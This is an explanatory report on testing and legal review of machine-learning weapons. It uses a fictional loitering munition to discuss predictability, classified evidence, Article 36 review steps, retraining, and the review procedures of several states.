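# Testing and Legal Review of Machine Learning Weapons When the Evidence Is Classified

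## What is being reviewed, and what outsiders cannot see

A machine learning weapon uses software trained on data, rather than written rule by rule, to perform a function such as recognising targets. Before a state puts one into service, its lawyers should decide whether international law would forbid using it, and its engineers should measure how it behaves. Both groups work largely from secret material. Outsiders, meaning anyone without access to that material, can include legislators, allied governments, rival states, journalists and ordinary citizens. If they hear that a weapon has passed its review, they must decide how much to trust that claim.

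Weapons have been able to find their own targets since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The same article describes the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly uses AI to pick out and attack targets even without a radio link to an operator. The two weapons differ in how they tell a target from everything else, and this difference causes much of the difficulty of testing and reviewing the newer kind.

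### Written rules and learned recognition

In most older weapons, an engineer wrote the targeting rule. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives two examples. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signatures of radar stations and jammers, and close-in missile defences select targets mainly by speed and heading. Anyone with the code can read the rule and work out what the weapon will do with a given signal.

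Nobody can write such a rule for what a tank looks like in a photograph, so a learned target recogniser relies on examples instead. People collect images, draw a box around each vehicle and label it. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels closely. Given a new image, the finished model outputs boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that nine in ten such objects are tanks only if testers have compared scores with the objects' true identities in similar conditions and found that proportion.

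In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) built a recogniser of this kind with about seven million internal numbers. They trained it on thermal images, released by the US military, of four vehicles at distances of 1 to 2.5 km. On new images from the same distances it reached 99.6% mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding the vehicles and penalises false alarms. At 3 km it reached 37.7%. The figure for the T-72 tank fell from 99.7% to 62.2%, and for a pickup truck from 99.5% to 16.3%. The researchers suspect that the targets had become too small and blurred and that the background clutter had changed. Engineers call such a gap between training data and actual use a distribution shift. The test at 3 km revealed a limit that was not written in any line of the software.

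Software engineers have a compact way of describing what went wrong, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) takes from earlier work by Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

R is the requirement, what people want to be true in the world. S is the specification, what the machine must do. D is a set of assumptions about the surroundings. The formula means that if D holds and the machine does S, then R follows. For a targeting weapon, R might be "attack only armoured vehicles". S is a text in a programmed weapon, but in a learned one a collection of labelled pictures stands in for most of it, and much of D (the distances, the weather, the kinds of vehicle) is implied by the choice of pictures and not stated.

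The model is still a definite mathematical object, and its internal numbers usually fix one output for every possible image. But there are far too many possible images to test them all, and *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to an input can produce chaotic changes in the output. The missing specification also hinders every method of checking. Formal proof needs properties to prove, testing needs criteria for judging behaviour, and a safety monitor needs conditions to enforce, yet *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that safety requirements for learned systems are rarely complete and formally stated.

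### A fictional munition

An invented weapon will serve as the example from here on. It is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving into a target. Suppose that the US Army is about to buy it. It works like this:

1. A soldier draws a square on a map, four kilometres on a side, sets a time limit of thirty minutes and launches.
2. The munition flies there by ordinary programmed navigation and circles. Its camera feeds each frame to a learned recogniser.
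3. The recogniser outputs boxes with scores for "armoured vehicle".
4. A few lines of ordinary code decide what happens next. If a score stays above 0.85 for twenty frames in a row, the vehicle is inside the square and time remains, the munition attacks. Otherwise it keeps circling, and at the time limit it lands and disarms.

While the radio link holds, the soldier can watch the video and abort. The munition does not wait for permission.

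An engineer can check most of this by reading it, except for the third step. The threshold of 0.85 is a written rule, but its effect depends on the recogniser. A higher threshold means fewer attacks on the wrong thing and more missed tanks. Wood assumes that states acting in good faith will err on the side of missing tanks. An outsider would have to take that on trust, since the threshold is one number in a file.

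The soldier has chosen a class of vehicle and an area, but no particular vehicle. That makes the munition an autonomous weapon system under US policy, which is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

### Predictability, understandability and control

People who debate machine learning weapons use several terms with different meanings to describe what they want from them. In September 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel. UNIDIR's press notice, *Mystery Machines* (2020), described continuing ambiguity over what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for military AI, which the study aimed to resolve.

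Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Marijan (2025) reports in *Through a Glass, Darkly* that Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it behaves in use as its testing and training data would suggest, and operationally predictable if its users can anticipate its actions. Wood quotes Holland Michel's example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is technically excellent, its operators cannot know what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels.

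Wood replies that the same holds for a soldier sent into the tunnels, or for the simplest computer program. On this view, the useful question is what the system will do given a particular input. That seems right for review, since a test can answer that question. What the munition will meet is a separate matter, which commanders influence by choosing where to draw the square and how long to let it fly. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (June 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to ban "unpredictable autonomous weapons" while allowing others under restrictions. In the operational sense, "unpredictable" would cover nearly all autonomous weapons, so the limited ban the committee wants probably needs a meaning closer to Wood's.

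Predictability also differs from reliability, because a failure can be predictable, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes.

Understandability is whether people can say why a system acted as it did. Holland Michel prefers the word to "explainability" because it also covers a person's ability to follow the explanation. Control is whether people can limit what the weapon does and stop it.

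A weapon can have any one of these without the others:

- Suppose that trials show the munition's recogniser mistaking one model of combine harvester for an armoured vehicle whenever the sun is low. Crews can predict the error and stay away from farmland at dusk, though no engineer can say what in the image causes it.
- An anti-radiation missile follows a rule that anyone can explain afterwards. The crew that launched it may have had no idea which radar would switch on.
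- A gunner can predict fairly well where an artillery shell will land, and cannot call it back.
- *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes an opaque recogniser that wrongly flags a person as armed. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If the same recogniser sits inside an autonomous weapon, the same error can become an attack.

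In that last pair, the recogniser is the same and only the control differs. Control is also hard to judge from the hardware. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission with an operator only supervising. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator in practice makes the final decision on every attack. Someone who photographed the drone, or even took it apart, might not learn whether its operator only supervises or approves each attack.

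Not everyone agrees that understandability is necessary. Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Wood thinks explanations help designers and troubleshooters far more than soldiers, who mainly need to know when the weapon will and won't work. Marijan objects that after a suspected war crime, investigators need some explanation to tell a malfunction from a human decision. Both can be right, since Wood is talking about soldiers deploying a weapon and Marijan about an inquiry afterwards. For approval before fielding, predictability probably matters most.

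### Three checks

The munition faces three separate checks on its way into service, and public statements tend to run them together.

The legal review determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions is the best-known source of the duty to conduct this review. In the United States, the military service seeking the weapon, here the Army, must ensure that lawyers review it. Directive 3000.09 requires them to consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. For weapons that also need senior approval, the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates the legal review.

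Policy requires a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the munition before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They ask whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and whether the testing is adequate. Some kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

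Test and evaluation means collecting data on how the weapon behaves under stated conditions and judging that data against stated criteria. The Army does most of this work. One Pentagon office oversees developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still changing the design, and another, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for trials in realistic conditions. The directive also requires verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification suits the real task. Verification is awkward for the munition's recogniser, for the reasons given above. The Department of Defense's developmental test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

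The three answers can differ. A recogniser that is right in 95 of 100 attacks might satisfy the contract, but the lawyer will want to know what the other five targets were, because hitting burnt-out hulks raises different legal problems from hitting school buses. The senior officials could turn down a lawful, accurate weapon because a soldier has too little time to abort. The lawyer and the officials both depend on the testers, so neither the legal opinion nor the policy approval can make up for test scenes that contained no buses.

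Outsiders can read a good deal about the procedure. The directive is public, though it may soon change because the White House ordered an update in 2026. The Department of Defense has also published a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), and a companion guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Information about particular weapons is harder to get. At a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, someone asked a Pentagon official whether any weapon had gone through senior review. The official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The groups could not learn from the briefing whether any such review had taken place or what it had found.

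### Classified evidence and who sees it

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing a piece of information would harm national security, and it restricts who may handle that information. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which rise with the damage officials expect from disclosure. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level, granted after a background investigation, and a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that document. A Top Secret clearance alone does not entitle a submarine officer to see the munition's test results. The most sensitive programmes add further access controls. Officials classify particular pieces of information, so the munition's existence and price may be public while its error rate at dusk is Secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive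 information* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction".

The checks on the munition produce five main kinds of evidence. Directive 3000.09 assigns duties but leaves access to the evidence to other rules, so the right-hand column below shows the access one would expect from those duties. Actual access will vary between programmes.

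| Evidence | What it contains | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled images of armoured vehicles, and of the trucks, tractors and buses that resemble them | The manufacturer's engineers; the Army's programme office, if the contract gives it access |
| Test scenes | Footage and live trials that the recogniser did not train on | Army testers and Pentagon test officials; the manufacturer, in part |
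| Error rates | Missed targets and false alarms, by distance, light and weather | Testers, the programme office and senior reviewers; the reviewing lawyer, often in summary |
| Failure reports | Accounts of particular mistakes, with footage and suspected causes | The unit involved, safety staff, the programme office and the manufacturer's engineers |
| Legal opinion | The lawyer's reasoning, and any limits on lawful use | The programme office, the General Counsel's office and senior reviewers |

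Few people, if any, see all five. The lawyer who signs the opinion may have read an error rate without watching any of the test scenes, and in that case relies on someone else's account of the tests, much as a legislator would.

Published research offers a rough parallel when readers can see a test score but not all the footage behind it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available recognisers on 3,316 frames of people and vehicles, filmed at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The best approached 30% average precision. Only the project's partners can access the full footage. This is an advantage because no public model can have trained on it, but it also means readers cannot check whether the labels are right or whether the scenes were unusually hard.

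Safdar and colleagues name the sites, the weather and the types of tank, and print a few sample frames. Their abstract reports "up to 99.6%" and leaves out the 37.7% at 3 km, but anyone can find that figure in the body of the paper. A government announcing that the munition had passed would probably release less, something closer to an abstract. The munition's equivalent of the 37.7% figure would be in a Secret test report.

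## The legal duty to review a new weapon

Article 36, the main source of the duty to review weapons, is a single sentence in Additional Protocol I of 1977, and it binds the states that have joined the Protocol. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that the drafters left the main terms undefined, and states and scholars still disagree about what they cover. Four phrases matter most:

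- "Study, development, acquisition or adoption" fixes the timing. The duty begins when a state starts to examine an idea for a weapon, and it returns at each later stage.
- "New weapon, means or method of warfare" covers more than things that explode. Means are equipment, and methods are ways of using it. Buchan counts high-altitude bombing as a method, and also attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones.
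- "In some or all circumstances" allows three answers: lawful, unlawful, or lawful only under certain conditions.
- "Any other rule of international law applicable" to the state brings in its other treaties, including those on human rights and the environment. Since states have joined different treaties, the same weapon can pass in one country and fail in another.

The standard manual for reviewers is the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006). It recommends starting the review at the design stage, returning to it during the testing of prototypes, and finishing before the state signs a production contract. Starting early can save a state from spending years on a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

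At the study stage, the fictional munition would have no recogniser to test, so the lawyer could review only the plan: which vehicles the munition should attack, in what landscapes, and what pictures the Army means to collect. This is also the easiest time to ask for pictures of school buses.

If another country later bought the munition, it would need its own review. Lawand and colleagues say a buyer cannot simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another state, and should get the relevant data from the seller before signing.

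### Who has the duty

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not, though both review their weapons. For the Army's munition, the question is therefore whether customary international law contains the same duty. Customary law is unwritten and arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

The case for a customary duty starts from the Protocol's wide membership. Buchan writes that international courts have sometimes treated very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom, and that the argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat a rule. He counts the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as an earlier version of Article 36. The Declaration's text, which Lawand and colleagues reprint, seems a weak precedent because the signatories reserved the right to reach an understanding with one another about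 future weapons, but none of them promised to review its own.

The main difficulty with treating the duty as customary law is what states actually do. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews, so most members of the Protocol probably neglect the duty. Custom is also hard to prove once nearly every state has joined a treaty, because few remain whose behaviour could show what states would do without it, a problem lawyers call the Baxter paradox. The behaviour of those few states therefore counts for a lot, and here it weighs against a customary duty. The United States conducts reviews as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel has praised legal reviews as the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons, but has not called them a customary obligation.

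Other lawyers argue for a duty to review weapons without relying on how many states do so. Lawand and colleagues reason that because a state may not use illegal weapons, it has to check the ones it acquires in order to apply the law responsibly. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, an article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, similarly argues that Article 36 is "not new law" and only codifies the duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. The Red Cross also relies on the first article of the Geneva Conventions, under which states must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war.

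Buchan accepts this last argument but thinks it supports a narrower duty. A state would have to review a weapon before fielding it, but not while studying it, and would have to check it only against the law of war. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano also report that scholars are divided and that some evidence supports a more restricted customary rule.

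The smaller duty seems better supported. If it exists, the Army must by law review the munition before soldiers use it, and only US policy requires anything more. A government can rewrite its own policy at will, but not a treaty or a customary rule.

### The steps of a review

Lawand and colleagues set out an order of questions. At every step the reviewer considers the weapon's "normal or expected use". The reviewer need not foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon unlawfully. Applied to the munition, the steps go roughly like this:

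1. Specific bans. The reviewer checks the weapon against the treaties that the state has joined and against customary bans, which cover such things as poison, chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. No treaty or customary rule currently prohibits AI systems as such, according to Vestner and Borgesano. The munition's casing needs a look all the same, because one rule forbids weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays cannot detect.
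2. Unnecessary suffering. This rule protects enemy soldiers. The reviewer weighs the wounds and deaths that doctors expect from the weapon against its military purpose. For the munition, nearly everything here depends on the warhead and almost nothing on the recogniser.
3. Indiscriminate weapons. Two kinds of weapon fail: those that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and those whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The reviewer needs data on accuracy, failure rates, the area that the weapon covers, and any danger that remains after it has served its purpose. The recogniser largely decides whether the munition can be directed at a target. Its effects depend on the warhead and also on the disarming mechanism, since a munition that lands in a field still armed may kill a farmer.
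4. The environment. The law forbids weapons expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to nature. One small warhead comes nowhere near that. A reviewer would still ask what the Army planned to do with thousands of them.
5. The Martens clause. Treaties since 1899 have contained a clause that protects people, in cases that no other rule covers, through "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience".
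6. Conditions. If the weapon would be unlawful only in some situations, the reviewer can approve it with restrictions, which then go into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer can also require changes to the design before approving it.

The second step can also depend on the recogniser. Buchan argues that a reviewer should let an autonomous incendiary weapon attack only structures or vehicles with nobody present, because burning people can cause unnecessary suffering. If the Army fitted the munition with an incendiary warhead, the recogniser would have to tell an empty armoured vehicle from one with a crew inside. That is probably impossible from the air, although a commander with good intelligence might be able to apply Buchan's limit.

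Lawyers disagree most over the Martens clause. Lawand and colleagues treat it as a separate test, under which a weapon that no existing rule covers is still unlawful if it offends humanity or public conscience. Buchan concedes that this reading would strongly constrain weapons that select human targets on their own, but he rejects it because state practice does not support it. He regards the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. The United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. On that view, the munition's reviewer could skip the fifth step. The Red Cross's view would require the reviewer to say whether a machine that chooses which tank crew to kill is acceptable to public conscience, which no test result could settle.

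### Judging a learned weapon from test results

Machine learning causes the most trouble at the third step. The Protocol refers to a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Whether a recogniser fits that description rarely has a yes-or-no answer, because it produces a count of right and wrong attacks that differs from one setting to another.

Suppose the Army's testers run 140 simulated attacks with the munition. In open country it makes 100 attacks and hits 97 armoured vehicles, two burnt-out hulks and a tractor. Near villages it makes 40 attacks and hits 31 armoured vehicles and nine buses and lorries. Overall, 91% of the attacks hit the right kind of target. A lawyer who saw only this figure might approve the munition for general use without knowing that more than a fifth of the attacks near villages hit civilian vehicles.

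No rule sets the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. Lawand and colleagues list accuracy and reliability among the things to examine, but give no threshold for either. The munition can clearly be directed at military targets in open country, so a total ban would be hard to justify on these results. The sensible legal opinion would probably permit use there and forbid it near villages. A lawyer will need a tester's help to judge, statistically, how firmly 140 trials support even that opinion.

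The reviewer must also decide whether the test scenes resemble the weapon's "normal or expected use". If the Army filmed in summer but expects to fight in snow, a good score on the summer scenes doesn't establish that the weapon would be lawful in snow. Lawand and colleagues recommend that reviewers have the power to order tests, which they could use here to have the test repeated in winter.

An enemy may try to deceive the weapon. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. The reviewer does not have to analyse every possible misuse of the weapon, but a soldier whose weapon is deceived in this way has hardly misused it. If an army expects its enemy to use decoys, flying among them is presumably part of the weapon's expected use.

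Buchan argues that even if a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians very accurately in trials, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain why it is accurate. This seems too strong for conditions that the testers have covered well, because a recogniser that is right in 970 of 1,000 varied scenes is not succeeding in them by luck. The concern is more serious for other conditions, where an explanation would help the reviewer judge whether the weapon will still be accurate in a new region or with a new model of bus.

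He adds that training data may be incomplete or biased, hackers may tamper with a system, and some systems keep learning after they enter service. In his view, the technical experts have to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to limit the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

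A review of a learned weapon is therefore likely to produce mainly conditions on the weapon's use. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which to use it. For the munition, the checklist might exclude villages, and farmland at dusk, where the recogniser misidentifies combine harvesters. Soldiers can follow such a list only if they can tell beforehand what conditions the munition will meet, and they may not know which farms are harvesting.

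### Rules that commanders usually apply

Commanders normally apply three rules of the law of war attack by attack, because the rules depend so much on the situation. Distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to reduce that harm, for instance by waiting until a street is empty.

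The reviewer of an ordinary weapon could leave most of this to the person who fires it. Even in 2006, though, Lawand and colleagues wanted reviewers to consider such rules as far as a weapon's design and foreseeable effects allowed. They gave the example of a weapon with a blast so wide that soldiers could hardly use it lawfully against a target among civilians.

Vestner and Borgesano go further for AI, arguing that reviews should cover all three rules whenever a system itself makes the assessments that targeting law requires. Vestner and Rossi reach a similar conclusion about AI used in targeting in an earlier article, also titled *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*. Buchan is more inclined to leave the decision with commanders. In his account, the reviewer asks whether the weapon makes compliance harder and, if it does, sets conditions and provides guidance.

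The munition shows how much is at stake between these positions:

- Distinction. No person confirms the recogniser's decision that a vehicle is armoured.
- Proportionality. Neither the recogniser nor the ordinary code counts bystanders. If a tank stops beside a clinic, the munition will attack it exactly as it would in an empty field.
- Precautions. Once the radio link fails, nobody can postpone the attack.

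A commander could still make the proportionality judgement in advance, for the whole square and all thirty minutes. That works in a desert, but in a town the commander would be estimating harm around a vehicle that nobody has found yet. Guidance to "consider proportionality" would add little, because the commander does not know when the attack will happen and the software does not assess proportionality.

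For a weapon like this one, Vestner and Borgesano have the better argument. If no person will apply a rule at the moment of attack, the reviewer is the last person who can check whether the design and the conditions of use make up for that. The reviewer might restrict the munition to places where the Army expects no civilians near armoured vehicles, or ask the manufacturer to add a second recogniser that cancels the attack if it detects people, though that recogniser would need its own tests.

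The review does not relieve the commander of legal duties. The reviewer cannot know the military value of a particular tank or how many people live on a particular street, so the commander has to judge these. That judgement has to be consistent with the reviewer's, so the commander needs to know which conditions the reviewer assumed.

### When an update makes a weapon new

The duty applies to a "new" weapon, but software can change every week. Suppose the Army wants to fix the munition's trouble with combine harvesters, so its contractor adds 3,000 pictures of harvesters at dusk and retrains the recogniser. The airframe, the warhead and the 0.85 threshold stay the same. Does the munition need another legal review?

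Buchan would ask whether the change is material. His example of a material change is software that defends a state's own networks and then gains the ability to attack an enemy's. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not count. He concludes that states need not review AI-enabled weapons continuously throughout their lives. The retrained munition seems to need no new review under this test, because it does the same job as before.

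Buchan names Australia's defence department among those who disagree with him. It has said that it will extend legal review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including in service. He lists the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders on the same side. Lawand and colleagues would also repeat a review more readily than Buchan would. They would do so after a modification and whenever new evidence emerges about the weapon's performance or effects, even if nobody has modified it.

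Buchan's test has several advantages. It stays close to the word "new", spares a small legal staff from reviewing every minor correction, and lets an army repair a dangerous fault quickly. If a full review took three months, soldiers might spend those months using the version that attacks harvesters.

The argument for repeated review is that retraining can have side effects. The recogniser might get better at identifying harvesters but worse at telling snow-covered lorries from tanks. This may change whether the weapon is lawful to use near a winter road, even though its purpose is the same. Buchan himself warns that systems which learn in service can develop behaviour that nobody tested. A reviewer would probably miss a material change in such a system without examining it repeatedly.

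Vestner and Borgesano borrow a distinction from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations. A new review is required after "significant changes" but not after "minor changes" that leave operational effects the same. They admit the boundary is hard to draw in practice, and think some systems may need repeated reviews even during a war.

For learned weapons, much of this dispute could come down to whether testing or the legal decision comes first. Nobody can know whether retraining was material until testers have run the new version through the old scenes. It would make sense to retest after every retraining (US policy has its own retesting rule) and send the results to the lawyer, who compares them with the assumptions in the earlier opinion. A short note may be enough if the results still support those assumptions, but the lawyer has to think again if, for example,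 the munition now attacks lorries in snow. Buchan could call that a material change, provided he measures materiality by the weapon's behaviour rather than its purpose.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether a weapon needs further review. Lowering the munition's threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 would take seconds and could greatly increase attacks on civilian vehicles. Moving the munition from a desert to a farming region involves no edit and might matter just as much. In its published position, the British defence ministry promises further review after any change in a system's "use or capability", which covers both cases.

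Buchan says that a state must also review a weapon again when its legal obligations change, and some states already consider rules that they expect to bind them soon.

### Targeting software that fires nothing

Armies also use machine learning software that only suggests targets. Buchan discusses three such systems that Israel used in Gaza, relying on press and human rights reports. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. None of the three carries a weapon, and human analysts and officers decide whether to attack. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so Buchan uses the systems to illustrate what Article 36 would cover and does not claim that Israel violated it.

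He concludes that all three are means of warfare. The definition he adopts covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Software that helps pick targets has such an impact even if a person makes the final decision. He leaves out software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

In his view, the legal review of Where's Daddy? would have to include a warning to commanders about excessive civilian harm, because the system's purpose is to find people at home. It should also require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack. A reviewer could raise both points without knowing any of the system's error rates, because they follow from its purpose.

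American practice is narrower. The United States reviews "weapons or weapon systems", and Buchan notes that it does not review means and methods more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation limits weapon systems to components with a "direct injuring or damaging effect". A program that puts a mark on an officer's map injures nobody directly, so on a literal reading it falls outside this definition.

This limit has some merit. The software informs an attack, but an officer decides whether to carry it out and must still obey the law on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Nearly everything in a modern headquarters also informs attacks in some way, so if contributing to targeting were enough to require review, lawyers might have to review even weather forecasts. Buchan's exclusion of maps helps, although it is somewhat harder to justify for a detailed map of enemy positions.

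But under the narrow view, the munition's recogniser might receive no legal review if the Army installed it in an unarmed reconnaissance drone. The drone would mark vehicles, and an officer would order artillery to fire at them. The recogniser would make the same mistakes as it does in the munition, where it is part of a weapon and its error rates go to the reviewing lawyer. How much the officer's approval reduces the danger depends on how carefully the officer checks the marks, not on whether the recogniser counts as part of a weapon.

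Some states have set the scope of review differently. The Netherlands and Switzerland agree that a missile's review must cover a targeting sensor installed as part of the missile. An Australian instruction from 2005, which Lawand and colleagues quote, included "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Software that waits for an officer's decision would not meet that description, but the draft would not decide what Article 36 covers.

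Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja think too much argument over labels weakens reviews. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), they support Copeland's approach, in which the reviewer asks what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. The law plainly regulates picking targets, so the recogniser in the drone would get a review. This looks like the most sensible practice, but it goes beyond what the United States accepts as its duty. A legislator who hears that "all weapons" have passed legal review should therefore ask whether the speaker counts targeting software.

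### What Article 36 leaves out

Lawand and colleagues state that Article 36 does not require a reviewing state to publish its findings or share them with other states. But they think members of the Protocol must share their review procedures, because Article 84 separately obliges them to exchange the laws and regulations by which they apply the Protocol. An ally could therefore ask how a member's lawyers conduct a review, but would have no right to learn what they concluded about the munition.

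Not all reviews are secret. Lawand and colleagues cite a 2001 presentation in which a US Army lawyer said that most American review reports were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests. That was long before learned target recognition became common in weapons. Buchan, writing in 2026, describes reviews as often classified or otherwise confidential.

Article 36 also sets no standard of evidence, such as a minimum number of tests, an acceptable error rate or a method for choosing test scenes. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) regards the lack of standard methods, together with limited state practice, as a challenge to the usefulness of reviews. Two honest governments could examine the same 140 attacks and disagree on whether to approve the munition for use near villages, and both could truthfully say they had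 complied with the article.

Expert meetings have tried to make states' review practices more consistent, though their advice is not binding. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises one that the Australian Defence Force convened in Sydney, with participants from eight states.

No international body checks whether states conduct reviews or conduct them well. Goussac and Liivoja recount that some states proposed an international mechanism for assessing new weapons while negotiating the Protocol, but the proposal found too little support and national reviews took its place. A British campaign group, also named Article 36, argued in a 2016 briefing that national reviews alone could not deal with autonomous weapons, because only the governments interested in having such weapons would review them and other states would have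 no formal way to object. The group also knew of no evidence that a national review had ever stopped a state from adopting a problematic weapon. Given how little states publish, that could mean that reviews rarely stop anything, or that governments drop failed weapons quietly.

Goussac and Liivoja are more hopeful about national reviews. They argue that a state can build confidence by being open about how it reviews weapons, even when it must hide the results, though they acknowledge that states have not agreed on a system for verifying treaties on military AI.

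A new treaty could fill some of these gaps, but negotiations have moved slowly. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree in Geneva to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, under a consensus rule. Government experts will instead draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, but states have put off deciding whether it will be binding.

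## How states carry out legal reviews

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so governments have designed their own. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent defence authorities a questionnaire, and its *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, not including China, Russia or Israel. The UK Ministry of Defence has also released *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), and the Australian Department of Defence has released its *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020). The table below draws mainly on these three sources. Some details may be out of date, since the American answers describe the rules of 2017 and the Australian instruction ran only to July 2023.

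| State | Who reviews | When | Force of the opinion | After a modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | An authorised attorney in the service that wants the weapon | No fixed stage, but before acquisition | The service may not acquire the weapon until it meets the legal requirements | Perhaps a new review, depending on the extent of the change |
| United Kingdom | Military lawyers at a defence ministry think tank | On committing development funds, on committing to buy, and on entry into service | Formal written advice | Further review after any change in use or capability |
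| Australia | The defence department's lawyers | At every formal decision gate, and before entry into service | No weapon may enter service without a review | New review if the change is material |
| Sweden | An independent delegation chosen by the government | When an agency submits a project, preferably early | Not binding, and the agency can appeal to the government | The delegation also reviews planned modifications |
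| Netherlands | A commission chaired by the chief of defence | When the ministry defines its need, and again before it asks for bids | Binding once the minister approves it | The commission can reopen an opinion on request or by itself |
| Germany | A defence ministry steering group led by lawyers | As early as possible, in phases for complex weapons | Binding unless overruled | Review of significant modifications |
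| Norway | The chief of defence, with a committee for hard cases | Usually at the concept or study phase | The committee only advises | Reassessment if circumstances change significantly |
| Switzerland | The defence ministry's law of armed conflict section | From the first specifications to the final decision to buy | A purchase needs a positive opinion | New review if performance or intended use changes |

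### Lawyers and technical experts

In Britain, only lawyers sign the opinion. Three lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, work at the defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, outside the services' chains of command. A lead lawyer follows each new technology and drafts the review, and a second lawyer checks and signs it. They consult scientists, doctors and engineers as needed. The lead lawyer also sends the draft to the team buying the weapon, which confirms that the technical description is correct.

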